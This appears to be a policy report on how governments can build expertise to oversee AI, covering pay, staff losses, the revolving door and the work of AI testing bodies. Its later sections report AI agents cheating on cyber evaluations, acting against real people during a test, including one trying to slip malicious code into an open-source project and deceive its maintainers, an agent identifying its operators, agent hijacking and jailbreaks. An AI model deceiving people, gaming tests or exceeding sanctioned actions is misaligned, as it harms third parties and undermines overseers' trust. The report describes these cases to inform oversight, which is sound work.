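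Quantum computing is closer to the older fields in one respect, because physicists have good measures of a machine's performance. They can check whether its error rate falls as its error-correcting code grows, and they understand the physics of the hardware better than anyone understands what a large AI model has learned. A government could also study each important machine closely, because there are so few. A machine's usefulness is much harder to judge, because a buyer has to predict whether a future machine will solve a valuable problem more cheaply than ordinary computers, which are also improving. No record of past purchases yet shows how accurate such predictions are.

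## Which expertise must a government hold itself, and can it hire it?

A government can contract out most of the technical work of overseeing AI and quantum computing, but it must employ people who can specify the work, find faults in the results and make the decisions. Britain has recruited such people for AI by paying well above its normal civil service rates. The United States is also recruiting technologists, but since 2025 it has lost far more than it has hired.

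### The intelligent-customer rule

A company that runs a nuclear site in Britain may hire contractors for work that affects safety, but it must remain an "intelligent customer" for that work. The Office for Nuclear Regulation's guidance, *Licensee Core Safety and Intelligent Customer Capabilities* (2024), defines this as the ability to understand when the company needs work done, specify it, set standards for it, supervise it and decide whether to accept the result. A government needs much the same abilities to be an informed customer for AI or quantum technology.

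When a company pays contractors to write its safety case (the argument and evidence that its plant is safe), its own staff must be able to check that the contractors are qualified, follow a suitable method and use correct data and assumptions. The staff must also understand the limits of the analysis, challenge it and lead in presenting the argument to the regulator. They do not need to be able to do the detailed analysis themselves.

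ONR considers direct employment generally the most secure source of this expertise. It also accepts staff on loan from a parent company, and contractors who train and work as employees do, if the company can show that someone will be ready to take over before they leave. It does not accept the firm that designed the reactor, even though that firm may know the plant better than anyone, especially before construction. The operator must always treat the designer as an outside resource and gradually bring its knowledge in-house.

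ONR says that decisions about contractors contributed directly to several accidents and near misses. Its examples include the Deepwater Horizon explosion of 2010 and the construction of the Flamanville reactor in France. These are case histories, so they cannot show how much harm the rule prevents.

The rule applies with little change to a government that buys AI or quantum computers. A regulator does not commission the models it oversees, but it may commission tests of them, and it then needs to be an intelligent customer for those tests. The developer, like the reactor designer, is the best-informed source available, but the regulator should not count the developer's knowledge as part of its own expertise.

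### What a government can contract out

The government can track the field partly by buying data and forecasts, which research groups such as Epoch AI already produce. It still needs a few people who follow the research closely enough to know which results should change its plans. *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*, from the Trump-allied America First Policy Institute, argues that a small team of informed analysts could have predicted trends such as AI's fast-rising demand for energy, but that the government lacked the staff and mandate. Such trends are easier to identify in hindsight, but a handful of analysts costs very little compared with planning power supply too late.

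The government needs legal powers or agreements to get access to companies' models and records, and it should hold these in its own name. A contractor can then use that access. If access instead depends on the contractor's relationship with a developer, the government loses it when the contract ends, and the contractor has a reason to avoid upsetting the developer. The government also needs someone on its own staff who knows what to ask for.

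Contractors can build most tests, but the government's own staff should decide which harms a test must detect and how to check whether it works, for example by planting defects to see if the test finds them. Cleared government scientists have to design at least part of the tests for nuclear and some biological dangers, because a realistic test may draw on secret information about weapons.

Interpreting results is the hardest technical task to outsource. METR and Anthropic staff could interpret the same internal evidence in several plausible ways, so a government that hires two evaluators may receive two different answers. It then needs someone who has run similar tests and can work out why the evaluators disagree, though that person doesn't have to be able to rebuild every test.

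A buyer must decide for itself what it needs, but it can hire lawyers and consultants to draft the contract and advisers to help it judge suppliers. Great British Nuclear, a state-owned company, sought an outside engineering firm to give its own intelligent-customer team independent assurance as it prepared to build small reactors. The firm would add a second opinion to an existing team, whereas an agency without such a team would depend on the adviser instead of the supplier. American states that relied more on consultants tended to pay more for roads.

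The government cannot contract out decisions and enforcement, although outsiders can collect the evidence. US purchasing rules forbid agencies to hire contractors for "inherently governmental functions", such as setting policy. Engin and colleagues describe a "non-delegable core" of decisions for which a human official must remain answerable, however capable the system that supplies the analysis. Their argument is about algorithms, but it applies equally to contractors. The line between collecting evidence and making decisions can be unclear, as it was when Boeing's authorised representatives checked designs for the regulator.

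Each of these tasks needs more than one person. ONR asks nuclear operators to identify posts that depend on one person and to plan for losing that person. Suppose an agency needs ten specialisms, each specialist has a 20% chance of leaving in a given year, and replacements take more than a year to find. With one person per specialism, the agency has an 89% chance of losing all its expertise in at least one specialism that year. With two per specialism the chance is 34%, and with three it is 8%. Departures tend to cluster, as they did when the thrift supervisors moved to Dallas, so even 30 people might be too few.

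### Public and private pay

The ordinary US federal pay scale was capped at $197,200 in 2026. The Office of Personnel Management's *Salary Table 2026-DCB* includes a 33.94% supplement for local pay levels in the Washington area, but the cap applies to the total. The Commerce Department, which houses the government's AI testing centre, uses separate pay bands, but the highest band in its *Standard Pay Tables* (2026) has the same limit. Special authorities allow higher pay for a small number of posts.

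UK AISI pays its technical staff more than a normal civil service salary by adding a "technical talent allowance". For a level 4 researcher, AISI advertised a base salary of £42,495 and an allowance of £42,505 to £52,505, which more than doubled the salary. The allowance doesn't increase the employer's pension contribution, which depends on the base salary alone. The Alan Turing Institute (2026), Britain's national institute for data science and AI, advertised research posts at little more than AISI's base salary.

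| Employer | Post | Pay |
|---|---|---|
| US federal government | Top of the ordinary scale, 2026 | $197,200 a year |
| UK AISI | Level 4 researcher | £85,000–£95,000 a year |
| Alan Turing Institute | Research associate to senior research associate, 2026 | £45,505–£58,482 a year |
| EU AI Office | Technology specialist on a temporary contract, 2024 | From roughly €4,000 a month before allowances |
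| Anthropic | Research engineer, 2025 | Typically above $300,000 a year, plus stock |
| US quantum companies | Experienced physicist, 2025 | Roughly $120,000–$200,000 a year, often plus stock |

The company figures are approximate because they come from job advertisements, and pay has probably risen since. They also leave out most of what the leading AI companies pay. In December 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's stock-based pay averaged about $1.5 million per employee, more than seven times the US federal cap. EU staff pay a low EU tax instead of national income tax, and the AI Office offered its lead scientific adviser about €13,500 to €15,000 a month, but AI companies still pay far more.

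Government and private-sector salaries overlap in quantum computing, so a government laboratory can compete for a physicist who also values research freedom and good equipment. But it cannot match the chance of a large gain from a start-up's shares.

Governments are unlikely to match AI companies' pay, but they may not have to. AISI recruited Geoffrey Irving, a senior safety researcher, from Google DeepMind, and several of its other leaders came from AI companies. People take such jobs for the mission, influence over policy or access to models from several developers. But they are more likely to accept a third of what they could earn elsewhere than a tenth, so AISI's allowance matters even though it leaves a large gap.

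Job security used to offset some of the difference in pay. In June 2026 the Trump administration put into effect a rule that makes some career officials in policy posts easier to dismiss, as Caputo describes. This makes public service less attractive to an expert whose job is to report unwelcome test results.

### Special routes into government

The United States has several ways around its ordinary hiring system. Under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970, a university or non-profit can lend an agency a specialist for up to two years, extendable to four. The institution can keep paying the specialist's usual salary, and the agency can reimburse it. Companies cannot lend staff under this law. DARPA hires its programme managers for fixed terms, usually three to five years, which brings in recent expertise but causes constant turnover. The US Digital Corps, a fellowship for early-career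 technologists, graduated its largest class to date in July 2026 (Robles, 2026, *U.S. Digital Corps graduates largest class of fellows yet*).

The largest recent effort is the US Tech Force, which OPM launched in December 2025 to hire about 1,000 mostly young technologists for two-year terms. OPM screens the applicants and sends shared lists to agencies, so each agency doesn't have to run its own competition. By mid-April the lists held just over 700 people, according to FedScoop's *OPM is floating hundreds of Tech Force candidates to agencies*. About a month later agencies had hired around 200 of them, but only about ten had started work. The total reached 500 by mid-November, half the goal (FedScoop's *Scott Kupor says OPM has 500 Tech Force engineers* (2026)).

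Retention is still unknown because the first two-year terms end in 2028. The programme also addresses a different shortage from the one in frontier AI. The housing department's chief information officer praised the candidates and said he would hire 50 to 100 of them if he could, mainly to modernise the department's systems. Some recruits may learn to evaluate advanced models, but recent graduates with general software skills cannot yet judge a developer's evidence about biological weapons.

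The America First Policy Institute says the government struggles to attract AI specialists because of pay caps, slow hiring and rules that make officials sell their investments. It proposes a part-time Tech Force Reserve and a special authority to hire "Highly Qualified AI Experts". A reserve would suit testing before a major model release, when an agency needs many people for a few weeks. It would be less useful for interpreting results over several years. Part-time staff who also work for AI companies would also have conflicts of interest.

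Britain has widened its pool of candidates by hiring from abroad. AISI can employ people of almost any nationality in technical posts and sponsor their visas, while most US federal jobs are open only to citizens. But security clearance limits what recent arrivals can work on. The usual levels require about two years of recent residence in Britain, and the highest requires about ten. A newly arrived researcher can therefore test a model's coding ability but may have to wait years to work with the most sensitive intelligence.

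Many people are interested in this work. The Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* describes a policy fellowship outside government. Not all of its applicants are qualified testers, and many may not want to join the civil service. Still, with that many people applying to one fellowship, slow hiring and low pay look like bigger obstacles for governments than a shortage of willing candidates.

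### American staff losses since 2025

The US federal workforce shrank by 10.3% in 2025, a net loss of nearly 238,000 people. Pew Research Center's *Federal workforce shrank 10% in Trump’s first year back in office* (2026), an analysis of official data, found larger falls at the Commerce Department (13.8%) and the Energy Department (15.1%), which have the most direct responsibility for testing AI and running public supercomputers. The number of staff with less than two years of service fell from about 375,000 (16.2% of the workforce) to 214,000 (10.3%), so agencies lost many of the recruits who would have become experienced specialists.

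By spring 2026, the government had lost more than 16,500 people in information technology (IT) roles since President Trump took office, according to FedScoop's *Tech Force director says roughly 200 have been hired through the program*. That is more than 30 times the number of Tech Force members in November. The administration also closed 18F, a team that built software for other agencies, and turned the US Digital Service into the Department of Government Efficiency.

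The clearest audited figures concern the tax service, the IRS. The Treasury's inspector general for tax found that 2,497 of its IT staff, or 29%, had left by January 2026 and that the agency had moved another 1,143 to other work against their will. FedScoop's *IRS IT department has shrunk 42% under Trump* also reports that the IRS described the changes as a simplification. Its chief executive told senators that the cuts had not harmed operations and that the agency had just completed its most successful filing season. A good filing season suggests that the existing systems kept running, but it is weaker evidence that the agency can still judge a new one before buying it.

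The US government also lost scientific expertise. More than 10,000 people with doctorates in science, technology, engineering, mathematics or health left federal jobs in 2025, or 14% of those employed at the end of 2024. An analysis by the journal *Science*, summarised in the Daily Beast's *U.S. Government Hit by Exodus of STEM PhDs Under Trump*, found 11 departures for every new hire at 14 research-heavy agencies. The National Science Foundation, which funds university research on AI and quantum technology, lost a net 40% of its staff with these doctorates.

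Some of the reductions were deliberate savings. An analysis found that agencies had refilled 20,600 posts whose holders had accepted the administration's deferred resignation offer (Newhouse 2026, *Agencies backfilled 20,600 employees who left government under the deferred resignation programs*). OPM disputed the findings, saying agencies had left about 85% of the vacated posts empty. Both can be true, and neither figure shows which skills the government lost. GAO found that OPM itself lost 35% of its staff between the end of 2024 and March 2026, so fewer people are left to manage the hiring of replacements (MeriTalk, *GAO Warns OPM Workforce Cuts Could Worsen Longstanding Skills Gaps*).

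*AI safety depends on government capacity. Washington is weakening it* (Federal News Network, October 2026), a commentary by Mary Ellen Callahan, linked these losses to AI. Callahan, who ran the Homeland Security office for countering weapons of mass destruction from 2023 to 2025, argues that any collective action on AI must include rebuilding the government's own expertise, starting now. In an earlier article for The Hill, Callahan opposed dismantling that office, arguing that no individual state has the resources to prepare for a rare but devastating biological or radiological attack.

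Most of the people who left never worked on frontier AI, so the totals overstate the direct loss. The best support for Callahan's argument comes from other specialist fields that AI safety needs. GAO found that staff cuts had reduced oversight of nuclear material security and that the National Nuclear Security Administration had lost more staff than it had recently gained (Newhouse, 2026, *Oversight of nuclear material security cut back due to civil service reductions*). Three experts told reporters that a small, changing group had replaced a larger White House team on AI and biological risks. The group included a junior fellow without a security clearance and two CIA employees with little expertise in the subject, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). A White House official said the earlier policy was inadequate despite the number of people who had worked on it, and that the administration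 was strengthening the policy.

That reply has some force, since a large staff can still write a poor policy. But a small team without specialists is less likely to notice where a policy is poor. Outsiders may also find it harder to follow the trend. *OPM pulls federal workforce data from website to assess ‘extent’ of information* (Heckman, 2026) reports that OPM disabled two public workforce dashboards in December 2026 while it reviewed how much of the underlying data people could access.

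### Regulatory capture and the revolving door

The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries generally acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit. Dickinson applies this argument to technology, where agencies that lack expertise turn to the companies they regulate for guidance. Officials who hear mainly from companies come to see the problem as the companies do, so companies can gain influence without bribing or even persuading anyone.

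Information already flows mostly from companies to government. Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap* reports that company-sponsored briefings make up for the shortage of technical staff in Congress. Meta spent $26 million on lobbying in the previous year, Google $16.5 million, and OpenAI and Anthropic a combined $6 million. According to The Jerusalem Post, OpenAI has held several briefings on biological risks with the White House and half a dozen agencies, and hosted more than 50 government experts at a summit. Such briefings are useful, but they are riskier when officials have lost the colleagues who could have checked what they heard.

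The movement of staff between government and industry, known as the revolving door, is a second source of influence. The Tech Force includes this movement in its design. MeriTalk's *OPM Expands Tech Force With 9 New Industry Partners* lists 37 partner companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI. The partners nominate employees for temporary government service and help create careers for members who leave. Managers on loan take unpaid leave but keep stock they have earned but not yet received, an arrangement the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel has approved. These managers have a personal stake in their employer's share price, and a young recruit may hope to join one of the partners in two years.

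Research on other agencies gives mixed evidence about how much this matters. *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (Tabakovic and Wollmann, 2018) found that US patent examiners granted significantly more patents to firms that later hired them, and were also lenient towards other likely employers. *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes* (deHaan, Kedia and colleagues, 2015) found that lawyers at the US financial markets regulator who later joined firms that defend clients against it had, on average, pursued their cases more aggressively, perhaps to show off their skill. The exception was a group based in Washington.

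One difference is how easily a future employer can see good work. A lawyer who wins a hard case becomes known for it, while an examiner who rejects a weak patent application gains little. If an AI tester finds a serious flaw in a company's model, and the finding is public or the company learns who made it, the tester may impress that company or its competitors. If the agency keeps its results secret and future employers can see only the tester's leniency, the tester's incentives look more like the patent examiner's.

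Defenders of the revolving door reply that few people outside the leading companies have trained a frontier model, so a ban on former employees would exclude many of the best candidates. Former employees know which records exist, which tests are easy to game and which technical excuses are weak. In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former OpenAI and Anthropic researcher, to lead its AI testing centre, then replaced him before he had finished joining (Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*).

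This argument supports hiring from industry more strongly than borrowing its staff. A former employee who has sold their shares can be as independent as anyone else, but a manager on leave expects to return to the company. Under ONR's approach, the government would also have to treat a developer's knowledge as an outside resource, however useful it was. The argument applies less to quantum computing, where universities and government laboratories still train people on advanced machines.

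### Safeguards and their cost

Governments mostly rely on disclosure, recusal and cooling-off periods to manage conflicts of interest. Senior US officials must publish their financial interests. A criminal law bars federal employees from working on matters that affect their own finances or those of an organisation they have arranged to join, unless they receive a waiver or an exemption applies. After leaving, they may never represent anyone before the government on a specific case they handled personally, and senior officials may not lobby their former agency for a year. These rules restrict what people do in a new job, but they don't usually stop a government tester from joining the company whose model they tested.

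European rules put more limits on which jobs former officials can take. EU staff must report any new job to their institution for two years after leaving, and the institution can forbid it or attach conditions if it relates to their recent work. Britain can ask its most senior officials to wait up to two years before taking a new job, but it has traditionally had little power to punish those who ignore the advice.

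Disclosure is the least burdensome remedy, but it only reveals a conflict of interest. Recusal deals with the conflict but can exclude the person who understands the model. That is a serious loss in a team with one or two specialists per subject, though a larger team can assign someone else. Selling investments removes the financial stake more completely, but it is expensive for employees of a fast-growing private company, who may not be allowed to sell when they want.

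A long cooling-off period may also put off candidates who fear they won't be able to work in their own field. A government could ease that concern by paying former testers while they wait, as financial firms do for departing staff on gardening leave. At the top of the ordinary US federal pay scale, paying 20 departing testers a year for six months each would cost just under $2 million annually.

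## How well do government bodies that test AI models work?

UK AISI has found dangerous abilities in frontier models and published the results, and Britain's cyber agency has based advice on them. UK AISI's American counterpart, CAISI, has also found serious flaws, but it has about an eighth of UK AISI's funding and has stopped publishing its evaluations. The EU AI Office has the strongest legal powers of the three but little public record of testing models. All three depend largely on developers' cooperation for early access to new models.

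### Budgets, staff and powers

| | UK AISI | CAISSI | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget | £66 million a year | $10 million a year | Part of the European Commission's budget |
| Staff | More than 100 technical staff | A very small team without a permanent director | More than 125 in 2025, including lawyers and policy staff |
| Legal powers over developers | None | None | Can demand information and evaluate models; the Commission can restrict models and fine developers |
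| Early access to models | Voluntary agreements | Voluntary agreements | An agreement with Anthropic for Mythos |
| Publication | Frequent test results and methods | Stopped by August 2026 | Mainly rules and guidance |

Besides its budget, AISI has priority access to public computing facilities worth more than £1.5 billion. The figure for CAISSI comes from the Associated Press's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. Assuming each specialist costs $300,000 a year, including benefits and overheads, $10 million would employ 33 people and leave almost nothing for computing. CAISSI has also struggled to keep a leader. The Commerce Department dropped its first choice of director in April 2026, the replacement resigned within months, and the head of NIST is now also acting director.

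The European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models since August 2026. Its AI Office can demand documents, test a model directly and appoint outside experts. The Commission can order a developer to restrict or withdraw a model, and can fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The office still needs people who can do the testing. In 2025 the Commission offered contracts worth about €9 million for outside help in assessing dangers such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control.

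A good relationship with a developer can bring access to its models sooner than a law does. AISI tested Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, the month Anthropic launched it. The Commission confirmed only on 1 June that it had agreed access to Mythos with Anthropic, according to PPC Land. At that time the Commission could not yet enforce the AI Act's rules for such models, so it might get access faster now.

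### The attack on Zero Energy

Zero Energy, the simulated company network that two OpenAI models broke into, is AISI's hardest so far. AISI built it with the American security company SpecterOps, and Britain's cyber agency, the NCSC, helped review its security design. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes separate zones for office work, administration and research, with protected internal traffic and software that monitors for attacks. Unlike in earlier tests, AISI had not planted a way in. Each model started on a computer attached to the network, without login details, and had to gain administrative control of the research zone.

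GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 that it completed, and an unrelated technical fault cut short a twelfth, according to Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Engadget puts the newer model's fastest run at 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50. At GPT-6.2 Astra's median price, 12 runs would cost roughly $2,000, but AISI spent five months building the network, so a government's main expense for a test like this is the people who can design it.

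AISI's results changed quickly between April and December:

| Reported in 2026 | Model | Simulated network | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Claude Mythos Preview | The Last Ones (small, weakly defended company) | 3 of 10 |
| May | GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| May | Newer version of Claude Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| May | Newer version of Claude Mythos Preview | Cooling Tower (industrial control system) | 3 of 10 |
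| December | GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy (hardened company) | None |
| December | GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 completed |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

The May figures come from Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026). The earlier results are imprecise because there were so few attempts. At 95% confidence, three successes in 10 are compatible with a true success rate of about 7% to 65%, while 12 out of 12 implies a rate of at least 74%. Chance is therefore a poor explanation for the change since April, especially as the later models faced a harder network. In The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026), AISI says it has no evidence that the acceleration will slow down.

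Several test conditions favoured the models. AISI had disabled their cyber safeguards, and nobody was defending the network. Some Windows protections were off because they did not work well in the simulation, and a setup error let the models reach internal systems that AISI had meant to protect. The network also had no cloud services, real users or neglected old equipment, so it differed from most companies' networks in ways that could make an attack easier or harder. However, AISI thinks better tools, a larger budget or a human guide could improve the models' results. The experiment is strong evidence that these models can take over a well-secured network by themselves once they have a foothold and nobody is watching, but it provides little evidence about whether they could get past an alert security team.

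The NCSC used the result in its advice straight away. Its deputy chief technology officer, Peter Haigh, told organisations to treat any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date and to fix vulnerabilities within hours. He thought it possible, and perhaps likely, that the newest models could break into some British company networks unaided. He also noted in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. The NCSC had helped review the network's design, which probably made it easier for its staff to explain both the danger and the limits of the test.

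### How cheap tests understate ability

Capping how much text a model may process makes its scores understate its abilities. Evaluators usually set these caps in tokens, which are small pieces of text. In July 2026, AISI's *More compute, more capability* warned that the understatement tends to be larger for newer models.

AISI ran models with different token caps and recorded how their success changed. About 8% of its narrow cyber tasks required at least 10 million tokens. No model with a budget below 30 million tokens completed The Last Ones, a task that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. The number of tokens a model needs rises roughly in proportion to the time a skilled person would take, so a cap rules out the longest tasks first, and these are often the most important for safety.

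When AISI raised its token cap from 2.5 million to 50 million, its 80% time-horizon estimate for the strongest models rose from about two hours to 14 hours. The estimated trend for models released over the past year also became about 60% steeper, which would shorten a doubling time of eight months to five.

GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy used 73.1 million tokens, 29 times the cap of 2.5 million. With that cap, AISI would almost certainly have found that the model could not break in. Even a cap of 50 million would have stopped at least half of the runs before they finished.

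Extra compute does not improve scores on every test. On one set of health questions, every model stopped improving within its usual compute budget. AISI thinks the gains are largest where a model can check its own work, for instance by running code. It now tests models at several compute budgets to see whether their scores have stopped rising. If a developer reports a score that was still rising at the compute limit, a regulator should treat it as a minimum estimate of the model's ability.

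Scores can also be too high. In July 2026 AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Evaluators therefore need to read what a model did during a run as well as count its successes. Sayash Kapoor, who studies how AI agents are evaluated, told the Associated Press that an agent may book the right flight, and so pass a test of the final result, after making a huge mistake along the way.

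### A test that affected real people

In July 2026 AISI discovered that AI agents in one of its cyber tests had acted against real people and organisations on the internet. AISI's *Incident Report* describes unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source software project and to deceive its maintainers. A maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of resulting harm.

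AISI had given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' cyber filters to measure the models' full capabilities. General security monitoring raised the first alert up to three days after the behaviour began, and AISI ended all the runs within about an hour of that alert. AISI acknowledges that it was too slow to reconsider internet access as models improved. It now requires a specific reason for allowing access and is introducing monitoring that can block an agent during a run. It tested the OpenAI models on Zero Energy with the internet off.

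A tester therefore needs isolated networks, live monitoring and security staff before it can safely examine a model's most dangerous abilities. Isolation also has to prevent information leaks. In April 2026, AISI found that an agent in one of its closed test environments had identified the organisation running it and one of the human operators. Much of the cost of secure facilities doesn't depend on how many models a body tests, so the gap in testing capacity between CAISI and AISI may be even larger than the gap in their budgets.

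### What CAISSI has found

A small team can still find important flaws, as CAISI's did in 2025 when it examined ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that uses a computer on a person's behalf. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that the team found two new security vulnerabilities, which at first seemed useless to an attacker. The team then combined them with agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads. The combined attack worked about half the time and could have let an attacker control the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites. Finding it took knowledge of both ordinary software security and AI agents.

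The centre has also published evaluations of released models, including a September 2025 comparison of three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with American ones. When testers used a common jailbreak, a technique for getting around a model's safeguards, the most secure DeepSeek model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. In July 2026 CAISSI and AISI jointly tested Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, and found that it trailed the leading American closed models in cyber ability. By August, members of Congress were asking why the centre had stopped publishing its reports.

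One product of its work has appeared since then. In October 2026 Scale AI, which builds tests and training data for AI developers, released DualChem, a chemistry benchmark it developed with CAISSI. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes 600 expert-chosen questions about chemistry that has both harmless and harmful uses. The government chose the subject and contributed its knowledge of the risks, while Scale supplied experience in building tests.

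Scale tested about 30 frontier models on the benchmark. They typically answered half of the questions correctly, and the best reached about 67%. Models usually answered even when they identified a possible harmful use for a question. Refusals did not become more common as the risk rose and the benefit fell, although Scale's researchers had expected them to. Developers could use that finding to improve their safeguards. The accuracy scores are harder to interpret, because a model can answer chemistry questions correctly without giving a novice enough help to do anything dangerous in a laboratory.

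Scale keeps the benchmark's questions private so that developers cannot train their models on them. But Meta, which develops frontier models, bought 49% of Scale in 2025. If CAISI uses the benchmark to compare Meta's models with others, it will need to control the questions and check the scoring itself. Max Fenkell, Scale's head of policy, says the government itself must analyse the results and make the policy decisions.

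### The June 2026 export controls

On 2 June 2026, President Trump ordered agencies to design a voluntary system for examining powerful AI models. Under the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, the director of the NSA uses a classified test of models' cyber abilities to decide which ones count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order states that it does not authorise compulsory licensing. NIST, CAISI's parent body, has only a consulting role in the system.

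Ten days later, the Commerce Department used its power over exports to stop foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. The restriction covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic employees. The company reportedly had as little as 90 minutes to comply, according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone.

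On 26 June, the Commerce Department allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed the same day that, under pressure from the administration, it would at first release its GPT-5.6 models only to a limited number of government-vetted organisations. The department lifted the controls on Anthropic's models on 30 June, and the company restored Fable 5 worldwide the next day, 19 days after the shutdown. In return, Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, coordinate with the government on future models and report malicious activity. Mythos 5 remained limited to approved American organisations.

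### What evidence did the public see?

The government did not publicly identify a specific threat when it ordered the shutdown. The fullest account of its concern is *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) by Anthropic, the company with the most to lose. According to Anthropic, the government's letter gave no details, and officials offered only verbal evidence of a possible jailbreak, which essentially consisted of asking Fable to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. Press reports traced the discovery to researchers at Amazon.

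Anthropic reviewed a demonstration and said it revealed a few known, minor vulnerabilities. It added that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them without a jailbreak. More than 100 cybersecurity leaders made a similar argument in an open letter. Their support gives Anthropic's account more weight, but the public still has no government evidence to compare it with.

Officials explained little more when they restored access. Bove (2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure that Fable had "alignment" with American interests. Fortune (2026) could not establish what Anthropic had done to satisfy the government before access to Mythos 5 was partly restored. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reports that it was also unclear why officials lifted the remaining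 controls.

A fairly simple experiment could have tested the main disagreement. Government scientists could have given the same code to Fable with the jailbreak, Fable without it, and GPT-5.5, then counted the serious flaws each found and could exploit. They could have published the counts without revealing the method. CAISI was an obvious choice because the Commerce Department already had an agreement to test Anthropic's models.

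The national-security case for imposing the controls is that the government had to decide before it could be sure. Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman (2026), in *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*, report that officials were concerned that military intelligence services in China, Russia and elsewhere could misuse advanced models. AISI had already shown that Mythos Preview could complete a simulated attack on a company network. If a jailbreak had exposed a similar ability in Fable, anyone with an account might have used it. Officials may also have had secret evidence. The government could reverse a suspension but not a successful attack. A senior White House official told Politico that the controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us".

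Critics object that the government used this power without a published standard. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the decision arbitrary because it was not based on a formal test or an agreed threshold. Export controls on AI normally target particular uses, such as weapons development, but this order stopped a whole service. The government's motives were also open to question because the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk in March and the two sides were still in court. A published standard would have made it easier to tell whether the order was a safety decision or part of that dispute.

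Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants this done through a transparent process set out in law. It also argues that applying the same standard to every company would stop nearly all new releases, because perfect resistance to jailbreaks does not seem possible. AISI's research supports the claim about jailbreaks. In February 2026, AISI described an automated technique that produces broadly effective jailbreaks against even the best-defended systems. A workable rule would therefore have to consider what a jailbreak lets people do that they could not do already.

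Urgency could justify a brief suspension while officials investigated, but it is a much weaker reason for withholding the standard for 19 days or for saying so little after the models returned. Anthropic says that the US government and AISI had helped to test Fable's safeguards before its launch, and the government still ordered the shutdown within weeks, so better access alone would not have solved this problem. Without an agreed threshold, both sides could look at the same kind of jailbreak and disagree about whether the model was safe enough to sell.

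The administration reportedly completed its voluntary framework in early August but did not publish it. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the framework is voluntary in name only. According to Just Security, the government would need authority from Congress to impose a compulsory permit system. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) notes that outsiders still do not know which models the framework covers or whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. A restriction on sharing could end AISI's early access to American models and deprive the allies of much of their independent evidence.

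### What voluntary access leaves out

Voluntary access has some advantages. The James Madison Institute argues that companies could show important new models to CAISSI a few weeks before release without any new law. Companies that cooperate can also give testers technical help they might not offer if compelled. For example, early access to ChatGPT Agent helped CAISSI's experts understand how the product worked before they attacked it.

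The arrangement works poorly for developers outside it. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that the White House framework leaves out open models and relies on cooperation that the government cannot expect from Chinese laboratories. AISI found in July 2026 that two leading open-weight models had cyber abilities similar to those of closed models released four to seven months earlier, down from a gap of six to 10 months through most of 2025. Haigh expects open models to match the two Astra models' cyber abilities during 2027. Governments can test an open model after its release, but by then they cannot recall it. Tests of closed American models still give defenders some months to prepare for abilities that anyone may soon be able to download.

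The June order also leaves gaps in how American models are examined. The 30-day period depends on a planned release to outside partners, so a model kept for a company's own staff may never qualify. The classified test covers cyber abilities, so a model unusually helpful with biological weapons but ordinary at hacking could fall outside the definition. Tech Policy Press also warns that further training can change a model's abilities with little compute, which could make an earlier test out of date.

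AISI relies on its relationships with developers, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, for access to their models. Because these companies can refuse access, AISI has a reason to avoid offending them. It has nevertheless published unwelcome findings. In September 2026, it reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks on software supply chains in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did. AISI was still able to test OpenAI's next model with its cyber safeguards off. This is encouraging evidence of independence, although outsiders cannot know what AISI has chosen not to publish.

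### Should CAISSI be closer to the White House?

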